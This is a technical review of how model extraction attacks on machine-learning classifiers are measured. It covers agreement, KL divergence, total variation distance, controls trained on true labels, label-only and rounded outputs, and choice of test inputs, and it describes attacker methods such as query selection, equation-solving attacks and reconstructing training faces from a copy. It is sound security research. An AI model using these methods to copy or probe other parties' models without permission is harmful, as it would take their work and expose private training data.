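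On an easier task, the student did copy its teacher's peculiarities. The teacher, a small network trained on only 200 MNIST digits, was 84–86% accurate. A student of the same design learned from the teacher's outputs on the full MNIST training set and on hundreds of thousands of extra images. It agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits, so it must have repeated at least nine-tenths of the teacher's mistakes. Networks trained on all the true MNIST labels are over 99% accurate, so they could agree with this teacher on at most about 87% of test digits.

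Even a student identical in design to its teacher failed to match it fully, so the student's size does not explain the weaker result on CIFAR-100. In one such test with ResNet-20 networks, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. It came close to 100% only when its starting weights were near the teacher's final ones. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm gets stuck in poor solutions. An attacker who trains a surrogate in the usual way faces the same problem.

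The attacker may have gained something useful even if the gap is small, because the control student also learned from a good teacher. The comparison therefore subtracts everything useful that the two teachers had in common, which is what an attacker who wants a working product values. Measuring the full value of the victim's answers requires a control trained without a teacher.

### A control trained on the true labels

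This second kind of control has the same architecture and inputs as the surrogate but learns from the true labels. Jagielski and colleagues included one in their attack on a large image classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. They queried the classifier with either a tenth (about 130,000) or all (about 1.3 million) of the training images from ImageNet, a public collection in 1,000 classes. The control learned from ImageNet's own labels for the same images.

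The table gives top-5 accuracy, then top-5 fidelity, as percentages. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if its true label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. Top-5 fidelity presumably uses the victim's label instead of the true one.

| Architecture and share of images | Control, public labels | Surrogate, victim's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 10% | 81.86 / 82.95 | 82.71 / 84.18 |
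| ResNet-200, 10% | 83.50 / 84.96 | 84.81 / 86.36 |
| ResNet-50, 100% | 92.45 / 93.93 | 93.00 / 94.64 |
| ResNet-200, 100% | 93.70 / 95.11 | 94.26 / 96.24 |

The best surrogate reached 96.24% fidelity, but the control reached 95.11% without querying the victim, so the attack added 1.13 points. Without that comparison, 96.24% would look like a near-complete theft. Substituting the control's fidelity for e in the formula for κ gives (96.24 − 95.11)/(100 − 95.11) = 0.23, which means the victim's answers removed about a quarter of the disagreement that the control had left.

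Even this gain is not all copying, because the surrogate was also 0.56 points more accurate than the control, and a more accurate model agrees more with a good victim. In the same experiment, Jagielski and colleagues took a ResNet-200 control with labels for a tenth of the images and also trained it to recognise how far an image had been rotated, which let it learn from the remaining images without labels. This extra training raised its fidelity from 84.96% to 86.29% without any queries to the victim, almost matching the 86.36% of the surrogate that had queried the victim but lacked the extra training.

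Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* how much of a surrogate's accuracy comes from the victim. Their basic attacker has a random subset of the victim's training data, ignores the labels, and queries the victim only on that subset. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and a BERT language model trained on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

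| Task | Victim | Surrogate, 10% of the data | Surrogate, 50% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54 | 79.21 | 92.09 |
| MNLI | 83.64 | 77.85 | 81.94 |

Shafran and colleagues then trained the same surrogate separately on the victim's full probabilities (soft labels), its top label alone (hard labels) and the true labels. Accuracy was nearly equal in all three cases. With 30% of the data, the surrogates also learned at about the same speed. They conclude that the victim served only as a source of labels, and that earlier work had credited attacks with accuracy that came from the attacker's data.

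This result is less surprising given their choice of queries. A modern network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly and with high confidence, as Stanton and colleagues observed on CIFAR-100. Its hard labels on those images are therefore almost the same as the true labels, and its soft labels add little. Soft labels helped much more when the attacker had little relevant data. When the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data and used random images for the remaining queries, soft labels raised accuracy from 26.4% to 47.2%. With 10% of the data, they raised it by only 1.25 points.

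In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from the teacher. They trained pairs of identical students on the same part of a data set, one with the teacher's soft outputs and the other with the true labels.

| Share of the teacher's data | CIFAR-10: true labels | CIFAR-10: gain from teacher | CIFAR-100: true labels | CIFAR-100: gain from teacher |
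|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56.9% | +4.7 points | 12.4% | +9.8 points |
| 10% | 74.2% | +6.0 points | 35.4% | +25.5 points |
| 40% | 82.4% | +3.3 points | 65.7% | +8.8 points |
| 100% | 85.4% | +1.5 points | 74.4% | +2.1 points |

Temperature may explain much of the difference from Shafran and colleagues' result. It is a number that divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities, and a high value raises the smaller probabilities, so they influence the student more. Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned it for each data set and found that the benefit shrank at low temperatures and with hard labels. An attacker who receives full probabilities can rescale them in the same way, unless the service rounds them too coarsely. So the claim that a victim supplies only labels holds best when the attacker has plenty of relevant data.

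In the same study, students never agreed with their teacher 100% of the time, as Stanton and colleagues had also found. But the more a distilled student's agreement with the teacher exceeded that of its label-trained twin, the more its accuracy did too. Lanzillotta and colleagues infer that matching the teacher may cause the accuracy gain when data is scarce. The correlation could also arise because students that learn the task better agree more with any good teacher. Adding a student of an independent teacher to each pair could separate the two explanations.

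A surrogate's 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of theft if a model trained on the same images with true labels also reaches about 92%. Shafran and colleagues compared only accuracy, so their result does not show whether a surrogate trained on the victim's answers repeats more of the victim's mistakes than a model trained on true labels does.

Labels cost money, so an attacker who gets them from the victim has still taken something of value. For CIFAR-10 the sum is modest. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 images with commercial services would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attacker who needs labels for only 3,000 images would spend less than $2,400 if each query cost under 80 cents. An attacker who needs 20 million synthetic queries would spend less only if each cost under 0.012 cents.

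Medical images are likely to cost far more to label, and Shafran and colleagues accept that the victim may then be the cheapest source of labels. A control trained on true labels might match the surrogate's accuracy, but the attacker could not have afforded to build it. A fair measure of what the attacker saved would compare the surrogate with the best model the attacker could have built on the same budget without the victim.

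## What does comparing output probabilities add?

Comparing the full probability vectors of the victim and surrogate reveals differences in confidence that label agreement does not measure. Few evaluations include this comparison. For attacks that exploit a model's explanations, Oksuz and colleagues list test accuracy, label agreement and the number of queries as the most common measures.

Comparing probabilities does not make label agreement redundant, because two models can return almost identical probabilities and still give different labels.

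### KL divergence and total variation distance

Let v_k and s_k be the probabilities that the victim and the surrogate give to class k for one input. The two usual measures are

KL(v‖s) = Σ v_k ln(v_k/s_k)

TV(v, s) = ½ Σ |v_k − s_k|,

where both sums run over all classes. With natural logarithms, KL divergence comes out in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. It runs from 0 to infinity. Total variation distance equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any group of classes.

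The table works through two pairs of outputs.

| | Victim | Surrogate | Same label? | KL(v‖s) | KL(s‖v) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided victim | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | No | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| Confident victim | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.40) | Yes | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 |

When the victim's top probability is 0.51, KL(v‖s) is 0.51 × ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.51) = 0.0204 − 0.0196 = 0.0008. When it is 0.99, KL(v‖s) is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.60) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.40) = 0.496 − 0.037 = 0.459. The divergence is more than 500 times larger in the second case, even though the labels match only in that case.

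KL divergence depends on which model comes first, because the first model's probabilities weight the logarithms. KL(v‖s) is large when the surrogate gives little probability to a class that the victim gives a high probability. KL(s‖v) is large when the surrogate gives substantial probability to a class that the victim gives almost none, as with the 40% in the second pair. Extraction papers usually put the victim first. For example, *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, a 2026 paper on graph neural networks, writes the attacker's objective as minimising KL(v‖s) over the query distribution. This order matches how attackers train, because the cross-entropy loss equals KL(v‖s) plus the victim's entropy, −Σ v_k ln v_k, which does not depend on the surrogate. As with agreement, a low value on the attacker's own queries is weak evidence of a good copy.

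If the surrogate gives a class zero probability and the victim does not, KL(v‖s) is infinite. For example, if the victim returns (0.99, 0.01) and the surrogate returns (1, 0), the total variation distance between them is only 0.01, but this single input makes the average KL over the test set infinite. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, though rounding can produce one. Evaluators can replace zeros with a tiny number, but the KL then depends on the number they choose. Here, the second class contributes 0.12 nats if the replacement is 10^−7 and 0.23 if it is 10^−12.

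The KL also depends on temperature. A model with logits z_k and temperature τ gives class k the probability e^(z_k/τ)/Σ e^(z_j/τ). Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order, so label agreement stays the same. But at τ = 4 the confident pair becomes roughly (0.76, 0.24) and (0.53, 0.47), and the KL falls from 0.46 to 0.12. Stanton and colleagues also multiply their training loss by τ², which would turn the 0.12 into 1.9. A KL from a training log is therefore not comparable with one measured at τ = 1.

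### From probabilities to labels

Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between two outputs whose KL divergence, in nats, is known:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

For the confident pair, the inequality limits the total variation distance to at most 0.48, and the actual distance is 0.39. For the undecided pair, both values are 0.02. The inequality also holds for averages over a test set. It doesn't give an upper limit on KL, which can be infinite even when the total variation distance is tiny.

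Total variation distance (TV) limits when labels can differ. If the gap m between the victim's two highest probabilities is greater than 2·TV, the surrogate must give the same label. This is because no class's probability can differ between the models by more than TV, so the victim's top class loses at most TV in the surrogate and any other class gains at most TV. For the confident pair, m is 0.98 and 2·TV is 0.78, so the labels must match. For the undecided pair, m is 0.02 and 2·TV is 0.04, so the labels can differ, and they do.

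Together, the two rules show that KL is at least m²/2 on every input where the labels differ. This minimum is 0.48 nats when the gap m is 0.98, but only 0.0002 when it is 0.02. Suppose a surrogate's average KL is 0.01 nats. Its labels can differ from the victim's on at most about 2% of the test inputs if the victim's gap is 0.98 on every input, but on all of them if the gap is 0.1 on every input.

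A surrogate can have a low average KL divergence from the victim and still disagree with it on many labels. This can happen when many test inputs lie near the victim's decision boundary, where the gap between its top two probabilities is small. In the extreme case, the victim returns (0.51, 0.49) for every input and the surrogate returns (0.49, 0.51). The average KL divergence is then 0.0008, but agreement is zero. An evaluator can detect this by reporting agreement separately for inputs with small and large gaps.

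### Copies that labels cannot tell apart

Probabilities are especially useful when two surrogates both agree with the victim on every test input. Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving attack on two-class logistic regression, which needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, produced surrogates that gave the victim's label on every input tested. The average total variation distance between the surrogates' probabilities and the victim's was below 10^−9 on both the held-out data and uniform inputs. Since there were 10,000 uniform inputs, the distance on any one of them was at most 10^−5. By the margin rule, the labels must therefore match on every uniform input where the gap between the victim's two probabilities is above 2 × 10^−5.

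On every data set with more than two classes, including the Iris flowers, the average distance stayed below 10^−7, with 260 queries on average. A model that recognises the faces of 40 people was harder to copy because it has 412,160 unknown weights. The attackers made only 41,216 queries, too few to determine all the weights, and the average distance was about 10^−3. The copy was still close enough for them to reconstruct the faces of people in the training data, and the pictures looked the same as those reconstructed from the victim.

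### Extraction as matching distributions

Some attacks aim to match the victim's probabilities. In *Marich*, Karmakar and Basu (2023) call a surrogate distributionally equivalent to its victim if pairs of input and predicted label have the same joint distribution under both models, for any input distribution. Both models receive the same inputs, so the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is the average of KL(v‖s) over the inputs. Requiring this average to be zero for every input distribution amounts to requiring functional equivalence for the full probability vector.

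Their attack, also called Marich, has a weaker objective:

minimise the average of KL(v(x)‖s(x)) over inputs x from a query distribution,

where the attacker chooses both the surrogate and the query distribution. Taken literally, an attacker could meet this objective by querying only inputs on which the models already agree. The algorithm does nearly the opposite. In each round it takes the inputs from a public data set about which the surrogate is most uncertain, picks a varied subset, and keeps those closest to earlier queries that the surrogate fits worst. It then asks the victim for their labels and continues training. It never sees the victim's probabilities.

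The attacker cannot compute the KL, so Karmakar and Basu replace it with the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the surrogate's output, which they present as an upper limit on the KL. Their proof assumes that the surrogate's output has no more entropy than the victim's, which is false when the surrogate is less sure than the victim. For the confident pair above, the supposed limit is 0.51 − 0.67 = −0.16, while the true KL is 0.46. Because the proof does not hold in general, the evidence for Marich comes from its experiments.

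Karmakar and Basu tested six combinations of victim, surrogate and public data. For example, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits by querying it with handwritten letters, and a CIFAR-10 classifier by querying it with ImageNet pictures. They compared Marich, a method for choosing queries, with five other methods that used the same number of queries, including random selection. Marich's surrogates had a KL divergence about 2 to 10 times lower than the others, and their label agreement ranged from about the same to roughly 30% higher.

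Marich is first or tied for first on both measures, but in some cases only KL separates it clearly from its rivals. Its surrogates may not have learned more about how the victim classifies, because KL also rises when a surrogate is more confident than the victim. Suppose a surrogate's logits are exactly twice the victim's. It gives the same label on every input, but where the victim returns (0.90, 0.10) it returns about (0.99, 0.01), for a KL of 0.13. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2 would remove the difference. Fitting one temperature to each surrogate before measuring KL would show how much of Marich's advantage comes from its surrogates being less overconfident in general.

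### Do KL and agreement rank attacks alike?

Agreement and KL divergence usually improve together when only the number of queries changes. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (Ahamed, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy, agreement and KL for attacks on image classifiers, some of which several parties had trained jointly without pooling their data. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without joint training, going from 5,000 to 25,000 queries raised agreement from 61.6% to 73.5% and cut the reported KL from 0.032 to 0.021. The two measures sometimes diverged slightly. When ten parties had trained the victim, going from 20,000 to 25,000 queries raised agreement from 70.2% to 73.4%, but the KL also rose, from 0.0186 to 0.0198.

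The comparison between architectures looks like a much larger reversal. With 25,000 queries and ordinary training, the copy of a ResNet agreed with its victim on only 66.9% of test images, compared with 73.5% for the small network. Yet its reported KL was 0.00032, about 1/65 of the small network's.

An average KL of 0.00032 per image is hard to believe. The models disagreed on a third of the images, and each disagreement requires a KL of at least m²/2, where m is the gap between the victim's top two probabilities. The average would therefore mean that this gap was typically below 0.05 on those images. A network that is 76% accurate on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to have such small gaps on a third of its inputs. For comparison, Stanton and colleagues report 77% agreement and a KL of 0.84 for a ResNet student on CIFAR-100.

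The software may be responsible. According to the documentation for *KLDivLoss*, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, the default setting does not return the true KL divergence. It averages over both inputs and classes, so with ten classes the result is ten times too small. The function also expects the surrogate's output first, as logarithms, and the victim's second, the reverse of the order in KL(v‖s). Ahamed and colleagues do not state how they averaged. Correcting for a factor of ten would still leave the ResNet figure implausibly low, so the calculation may also have divided by something else, such as the number of images in a batch. Until the calculation is clear, the comparison between architectures is not evidence that the two measures disagree.

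### When an attacker needs the probabilities

Membership inference works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. In a simple version, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model's top probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the attacker would guess this from the output of the confident victim above but not from the surrogate's, although both models predict the same label.

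Karmakar and Basu tested how much information their surrogates carried by running membership inference on them. The table gives the share of correct guesses for two victims trained on MNIST digits and queried with letters. Three-quarters of the records came from the training set, so always guessing "member" would score 75%.

| Victim | Attack on the victim itself | On the Marich surrogate | On the best rival surrogate |
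|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.0% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Convolutional network | 90.0% | 90.6% | 90.7% |

The lower KL goes with better membership inference for logistic regression but not for the convolutional network. The test is also easier than real membership inference because the members were digits and the non-members were letters, so a surrogate could do well just by being more confident about digits. Using digits the victim had not trained on as non-members would remove this shortcut.

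Confidence also matters to an attacker who uses the copy to make decisions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. A clinic with such a model could act on the confident predictions and send the other cases to a doctor. Stanton and colleagues found that among students trained on an ensemble of teachers, the one that matched the ensemble best was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. This benefit depends on the victim's own calibration, since a faithful copy of an overconfident model is also overconfident.

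### When the service hides its probabilities

An outsider can compute KL divergence and total variation distance only if the service returns a probability for every class, and many services don't. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) reports that, at the time, Clarifai returned the ten highest-scoring labels and Google Cloud Vision up to 20, out of more than 10,000.

When a service returns only its top-k probabilities, the evaluator can still bound how far the surrogate's outputs are from the victim's. Suppose the service returns only 0.70 and 0.20, and the surrogate gives the same two classes 0.60 and 0.25. The victim then has 0.10 left for all other classes, and the surrogate has 0.15. Total variation distance must lie between 0.10 and 0.20, depending on how much these remainders fall on the same classes. Grouping all the other classes into one gives a lower bound of 0.023 on the KL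 divergence, but the true value could be far higher because the surrogate may give almost no probability to the class that holds the victim's remaining 0.10.

Rounding causes different errors. If the victim's output is (0.994, 0.003, 0.003) and the service rounds to two decimals, the evaluator sees (0.99, 0, 0). A perfect copy then gets a KL divergence of −0.004, which would be impossible if the rounded probabilities still summed to 1. Rounding ten class probabilities to two decimals can shift the total variation distance by up to 0.025. BigML's scores had five decimals when Tramèr and colleagues tested it, far too few to confirm a distance of 10^−9.

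If the service returns only labels, the evaluator might treat each label as a probability of 1. KL then becomes −ln s, where s is the surrogate's probability for that label. This can rank a perfect copy below a worse surrogate. If the victim's underlying probabilities are (0.51, 0.49) and it returns the first label, a perfect copy scores 0.67, while a surrogate that outputs (1, 0) scores 0, the best possible value. Agreement is the better measure here. If the service draws its answers at random, the evaluator can learn something about its probabilities by repeating queries, which matters when the copied model writes text.

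Karmakar and Basu avoided these problems because they owned the victims and could read the probabilities, although their simulated attacker received only labels.

Restricting the output also makes extraction harder, but how much harder varies widely. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* ran Knockoff Nets against five image classifiers, first with full probabilities and then with labels alone, and measured test accuracy.

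| Task | Classes | Victim | Surrogate, full probabilities | Surrogate, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Retinal scans | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

The paper attributes the loss to the number of classes, because a label reveals less of the probability vector when there are more classes. The two largest losses fit this explanation, but CIFAR-10 lost 17.5 points with ten classes, while traffic signs lost less than one point with 43 classes.

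Rounding the probabilities protects less. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals did not weaken their equation-solving attack on multiclass logistic regression. Rounding to two or three did, but the attack still did far better than one using labels alone. Against *ES Attack* (2020), which trains its surrogate on synthetic queries, rounding to two decimals had no effect, and even rounding every score to 0 or 1 usually left the surrogate over 80% accurate. A service can also distort its probabilities deliberately. *DivQAT* (2025) measures this distortion by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. By the margin rule, a distortion smaller than the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities cannot change the label that honest users receive. An evaluator who reports KL against such a service has to specify whether it was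 computed with the original or the distorted probabilities, because a surrogate can match the distorted ones closely and still be far from the original ones.

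## Why does agreement depend on the inputs it is measured on?

Suppose a victim model takes a number from 0 to 100 and returns one of two labels, and its real inputs all lie between 20 and 80. A surrogate returns the same label as the victim inside that range and the other label outside it. An evaluator could truthfully report that the two models agree on 100% of real inputs, 60% of inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, or 0% of inputs outside the real range.

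Shafran and colleagues use a similar picture to show why queries outside the real range may be wasted. Their victim separates points in a plane with a straight line, and real points have an x-coordinate between 20 and 80. If the same line continues from 0 to 100, the attacker only has to estimate its slope and can use points from anywhere. If the victim uses a different line on each side of the real range, five numbers describe the boundary, although the victim's output for real points is the same. An attacker who doesn't know where the real range lies has to estimate all five.

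They also gave working classifiers this property. Their modified victim returns the original model's probabilities when the original is confident, and made-up but consistent probabilities otherwise. Attackers who had little of the victim's own data and relied on other queries got less accurate surrogates, in some cases worse than they would have got without those queries. A faithful copy of the original model would agree with the modified victim on most ordinary images but on far fewer other images.

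### How far one figure carries over to another

Let P and Q be two sources of inputs with densities p(x) and q(x), which measure how heavily each source samples the area around x. If p(x) is never more than B times q(x), then

disagreement on inputs from P ≤ B × disagreement on inputs from Q.

The rule holds because a disagreement rate is the total probability of the inputs on which the models disagree, and each of those inputs has at most B times the density under P that it has under Q.

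In the example above, real inputs have density 1/60 between 20 and 80, and uniform inputs have density 1/100 everywhere, so B is 5/3. A surrogate that disagrees with the victim on 3% of uniform inputs can therefore disagree on at most 5% of real ones. No value of B gives a bound in the opposite direction, because real inputs have zero density outside their range, where uniform inputs still have density 1/100. A surrogate that agrees with the victim on every real input could still disagree anywhere in the other 40% of the input space.

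A few real inputs outside the range from 20 to 80 help only slightly. Suppose 1% of real inputs are spread evenly outside that range. Uniform inputs are then 40 times as dense there as real ones. The surrogate in the example now disagrees with the victim on 1% of real inputs and still on 40% of uniform inputs, the most the rule allows.

The rule also helps interpret theoretical guarantees, which often cover only uniform inputs. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) studies services that give a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation, which is the nearest input that would have been accepted. Each explanation gives the attacker one point on the victim's decision boundary and the boundary's direction there. If the accepted region is convex and smooth, n explanations enclose it in a flat-sided shape. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the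 expected disagreement on uniform inputs then shrinks at the rate n^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of features.

Halving the disagreement takes twice as many queries with three features, but 2,048 (2^11) times as many with 23. Even then, the guarantee bounds disagreement on real applicants only up to the factor B, which can be enormous when the data has many features and real records occupy a small part of the input space.

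### Four kinds of test input

Most studies measure agreement on in-distribution inputs, usually the victim's held-out test set. These inputs matter most to a thief, who wants a copy that performs the victim's task. They also matter for membership inference, although Jagielski and colleagues point out that this attacker needs the surrogate to match the victim on unusual records too. In their experiments on pictures of clothing, the surrogate matched the victim most easily on the test images that were most typical of their class. Test-set agreement can mislead because typical examples dominate the set, so a surrogate could disagree with the victim on most of the unusual records and still lose only a point or two of agreement.

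Uniform sampling gives every permitted input the same chance of selection, so it suits an attacker who wants functional equivalence. If real inputs occupy a tiny part of the input space, agreement on uniform inputs can be higher or lower than agreement on real ones. A useless copy can also score highly. If a filter labels 99.9% of its input space "not spam", a surrogate that always answers "not spam" agrees with it on 99.9% of uniform inputs.

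Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the victim's training data, such as holiday photographs for a classifier of chest X-rays. Agreement on these inputs matters to an attacker who plans to use the copy in a new setting or swap it unnoticed into a system that sometimes receives strange inputs. The term covers any source other than that of the training data, so two studies that report out-of-distribution agreement may have tested on entirely different kinds of input. Many of these inputs also belong to none of the victim's classes. The victim still has to pick a class, but no class is correct, so the two models can't agree simply by both being right.

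An attacker who plans to evade the victim model needs the surrogate to agree with it on adversarial examples. That agreement depends on how much each input was changed and on which model the evaluator used to make the examples. The evaluator can use examples made on the victim to test whether the surrogate reacts to the change as the victim does, and examples made on the surrogate to measure the transfer rate, which is the share that also fool the victim.

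A single study can use "agreement" for scores measured on more than one of these distributions. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) reports agreement for five data sets. For the three real ones, which cover credit and housing, it measures agreement on held-out records. The other two consist of points drawn uniformly from a square, so their in-distribution inputs are also uniform inputs and B is 1. A score of 99% therefore means agreement across nearly the whole input space for the artificial data, but only in the region around real records for the credit data.

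### Random pixels and small tables

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in a photograph but not in an image of random pixels. Dividing each colour channel of a 32-by-32 image into pairs of neighbouring pixels gives 1,536 pairs. Two random values from 0 to 255 differ by at most 50 with probability 0.36. If at least nine-tenths of the pairs in a photograph are that close, the chance that a random image meets even this loose condition is below 10^−430.

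Shafran and colleagues put the chance of drawing an in-distribution input at random much higher, at one in ten million for their CIFAR-10 models and one in 10,000 for the language task MNLI. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as in-distribution. But even at one in ten million, an evaluator who drew 10,000 uniformly random images would get an in-distribution one in only about one of every thousand tests. For image classifiers, agreement on uniformly random inputs therefore measures how similarly two models label random noise, which someone stealing a model has no reason to care about.

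Agreement on uniformly sampled inputs is also weak evidence of functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks whose output is zero on nearly every input. In a network of width 3k, the output is non-zero on at most a fraction p^−k of the input space, where p is the number of values each feature can take. With 256 values and k = 4, that is at most about one input in 4.3 billion. A surrogate that always returned zero would almost certainly match this victim on 10,000 uniformly sampled inputs, even though it would reproduce none of the victim's non-zero outputs.

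Such surprises are less likely when few different records are possible. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses a version of the COMPAS reoffending data with five features, three of them yes-or-no and two with a limited set of ordered values. If those two had 20 possible values each, only 2^3 × 20^2 = 3,200 different records could exist, and the paper's 3,000 uniform test inputs would cover about 60% of them. Some of those records may describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 20 previous convictions, but a functionally equivalent copy must match the original model on them too.

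On these records, Khouna and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Four variants of the usual approach, which trains a surrogate on the service's answers, reached 99–100% agreement on uniform inputs and 98–100% on the test set. Khouna and colleagues conclude that the two figures are often very well aligned. This is reassuring for small tables, but the copies were nearly perfect, so the two figures had little room to differ.

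Agreement on test records and agreement on uniformly random inputs differ more when the copy is worse or the data has more features. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network that predicts a person's race from about a hundred features of a census record. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the network on 98.17% of test records but only 94.32% of uniform inputs, so it disagreed about three times as often on the uniform inputs. With ten times as many queries, both agreement rates were above 99.9%.

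Dissanayake and Dutta found a case in which the choice of inputs changes which counterfactual explanations appear to leak more about a model. They trained surrogates on 100 queries to a classifier of home-equity credit applications and varied the method that generated the explanations. Under standard training, surrogates trained with C-CHVAE explanations agreed with the victim on 77% of test records and 90% of uniform inputs. Those trained with ROAR explanations agreed on 91% of test records and 87% of uniform inputs.

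### Missing leaves in decision trees

A decision tree puts each input through a series of checks, such as whether income exceeds a threshold, until it reaches a leaf, which supplies the label. The leaves divide the input space into boxes. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the tree throughout one box, which contains a share t of the test records and a share u of the input space. This adds t to the disagreement on test data and u to the disagreement on uniformly sampled inputs. A small box can contain many test records and a large box can contain few, so either t or u can be larger.

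Tramèr and colleagues attacked trees from BigML's public gallery. BigML returned a label and a confidence score for each query, and the attackers treated this pair as the leaf's identifier. Starting from a random input, they varied one feature at a time to find the values at which the identifier changed, then used those values to reach new leaves. This method overlooks a split if the leaves on both sides have the same label and confidence.

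The attackers also tried incomplete queries, which leave some features blank. BigML answered these from the point in the tree where it needed a missing feature, so they could trace the tree from the top down. The table gives the percentage agreement between the copies and the victims, first on test data and then on uniform inputs.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Complete queries only | With incomplete queries |
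|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 100.00 / 100.00 | 100.00 / 100.00 |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 92.45 / 86.40 | 100.00 / 100.00 |
| General social survey | 159 | 113 | 99.98 / 99.61 | 100.00 / 99.65 |
| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 99.13 / 99.90 | 99.81 / 99.99 |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 87.20 / 100.00 | 99.70 / 100.00 |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 100.00 / 100.00 | 100.00 / 100.00 |

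The steak-survey tree has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers, and Tramèr and colleagues explain that the attack with complete queries reached only a fraction of the leaves. The copy was wrong on 13.60% of uniform inputs and 7.55% of test records, so its mistakes were mostly in parts of the input space where real survey answers are relatively rare.

The email-spam tree has the opposite pattern, with a disagreement of 12.80% on test data and none on uniform inputs. Tramèr and colleagues do not explain this, but it can result from the shape of the boxes. The tree has 46 features and is up to 29 tests deep. Suppose one leaf requires ten features to lie in the lowest tenth of their ranges. A uniform input reaches it with probability 10^−10. But if the features are word frequencies, most will be at or near zero in any real message, so the leaf could hold a large share of all email. A copy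 that gets this leaf wrong would fail on real messages and still show no disagreement on uniform inputs.

The density rule gives a minimum for how concentrated the real messages are. If 10,000 uniform inputs produce no disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. With 12.80% disagreement on test data, B must be at least 12.80/0.03, or roughly 430, which means that real messages are hundreds of times as dense as uniform inputs somewhere in the input space.

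Oksuz and colleagues argue that uniform sampling is preferable when a study claims to have recovered a model's function, because natural test data may never reach some branches of a tree. The social-survey tree supports this argument. With incomplete queries, its copy matched the victim on all test records but differed on 0.35% of uniform inputs, so the test set alone would have suggested a perfect copy. The spam tree shows that uniform inputs alone are not enough either. A claim of functional recovery needs agreement measured on both test data and uniform inputs, since a disagreement on either refutes it.

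An evaluator who has both trees can measure disagreement without sampling. A leaf of one tree overlaps a leaf of the other in a single box or not at all, so two trees with 219 leaves each have at most 219^2 = 47,961 overlaps. Comparing the labels on every overlap shows whether the trees are functionally equivalent. Adding up the sizes of the overlaps where the labels differ gives the exact disagreement on uniform inputs, and counting the test records in those overlaps gives the disagreement on test data.

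For random forests, the number of overlaps can become unmanageable, but a service's explanations can prove that a copy matches everywhere if they give enough information. In the main attack by Khouna and colleagues, the attacker picks a region and asks the service for the input nearest to its centre that has a different label. If the service finds none, the entire region must have one label. If it finds one, the attacker splits the region there and repeats the procedure on both parts. On the COMPAS forests, this took between 74 and 148 queries on average and produced copies that were certain to match everywhere, because the explanations rule out exceptions that sampling could miss.

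### Repeating the same training run

Two neural networks trained on the same data can differ because their starting weights are random, the training examples come in a random order, and the arithmetic on graphics processors can vary slightly from run to run. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

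They used a victim to label a training set and trained surrogates on it with ordinary supervised learning. In one setting, the surrogates had the same random starting weights and the same order of examples as the victim. In the others, the surrogates shared only one of these, or neither. They ran each setting ten times.

Jagielski and colleagues then measured agreement on the test images, on adversarial examples and on random pixels. They made the adversarial examples by moving each pixel of the test images up or down by 25 on the scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction increased the victim's loss. The table gives agreement in per cent.

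| Inputs | Same weights and order | Same order only | Same weights only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| Uniform inputs | 65.7 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 60.2 |

The paper doesn't make clear which models these figures compare. The text describes agreement between the ten models obtained in each setting, but the table's caption describes the figures as the surrogates' fidelity to the victim. The text also states that when the starting weights and order are fixed, the only remaining variation is in processor arithmetic. That fits a comparison between surrogates better, because they all learn from the victim's outputs, while the victim presumably learned from the original labels.

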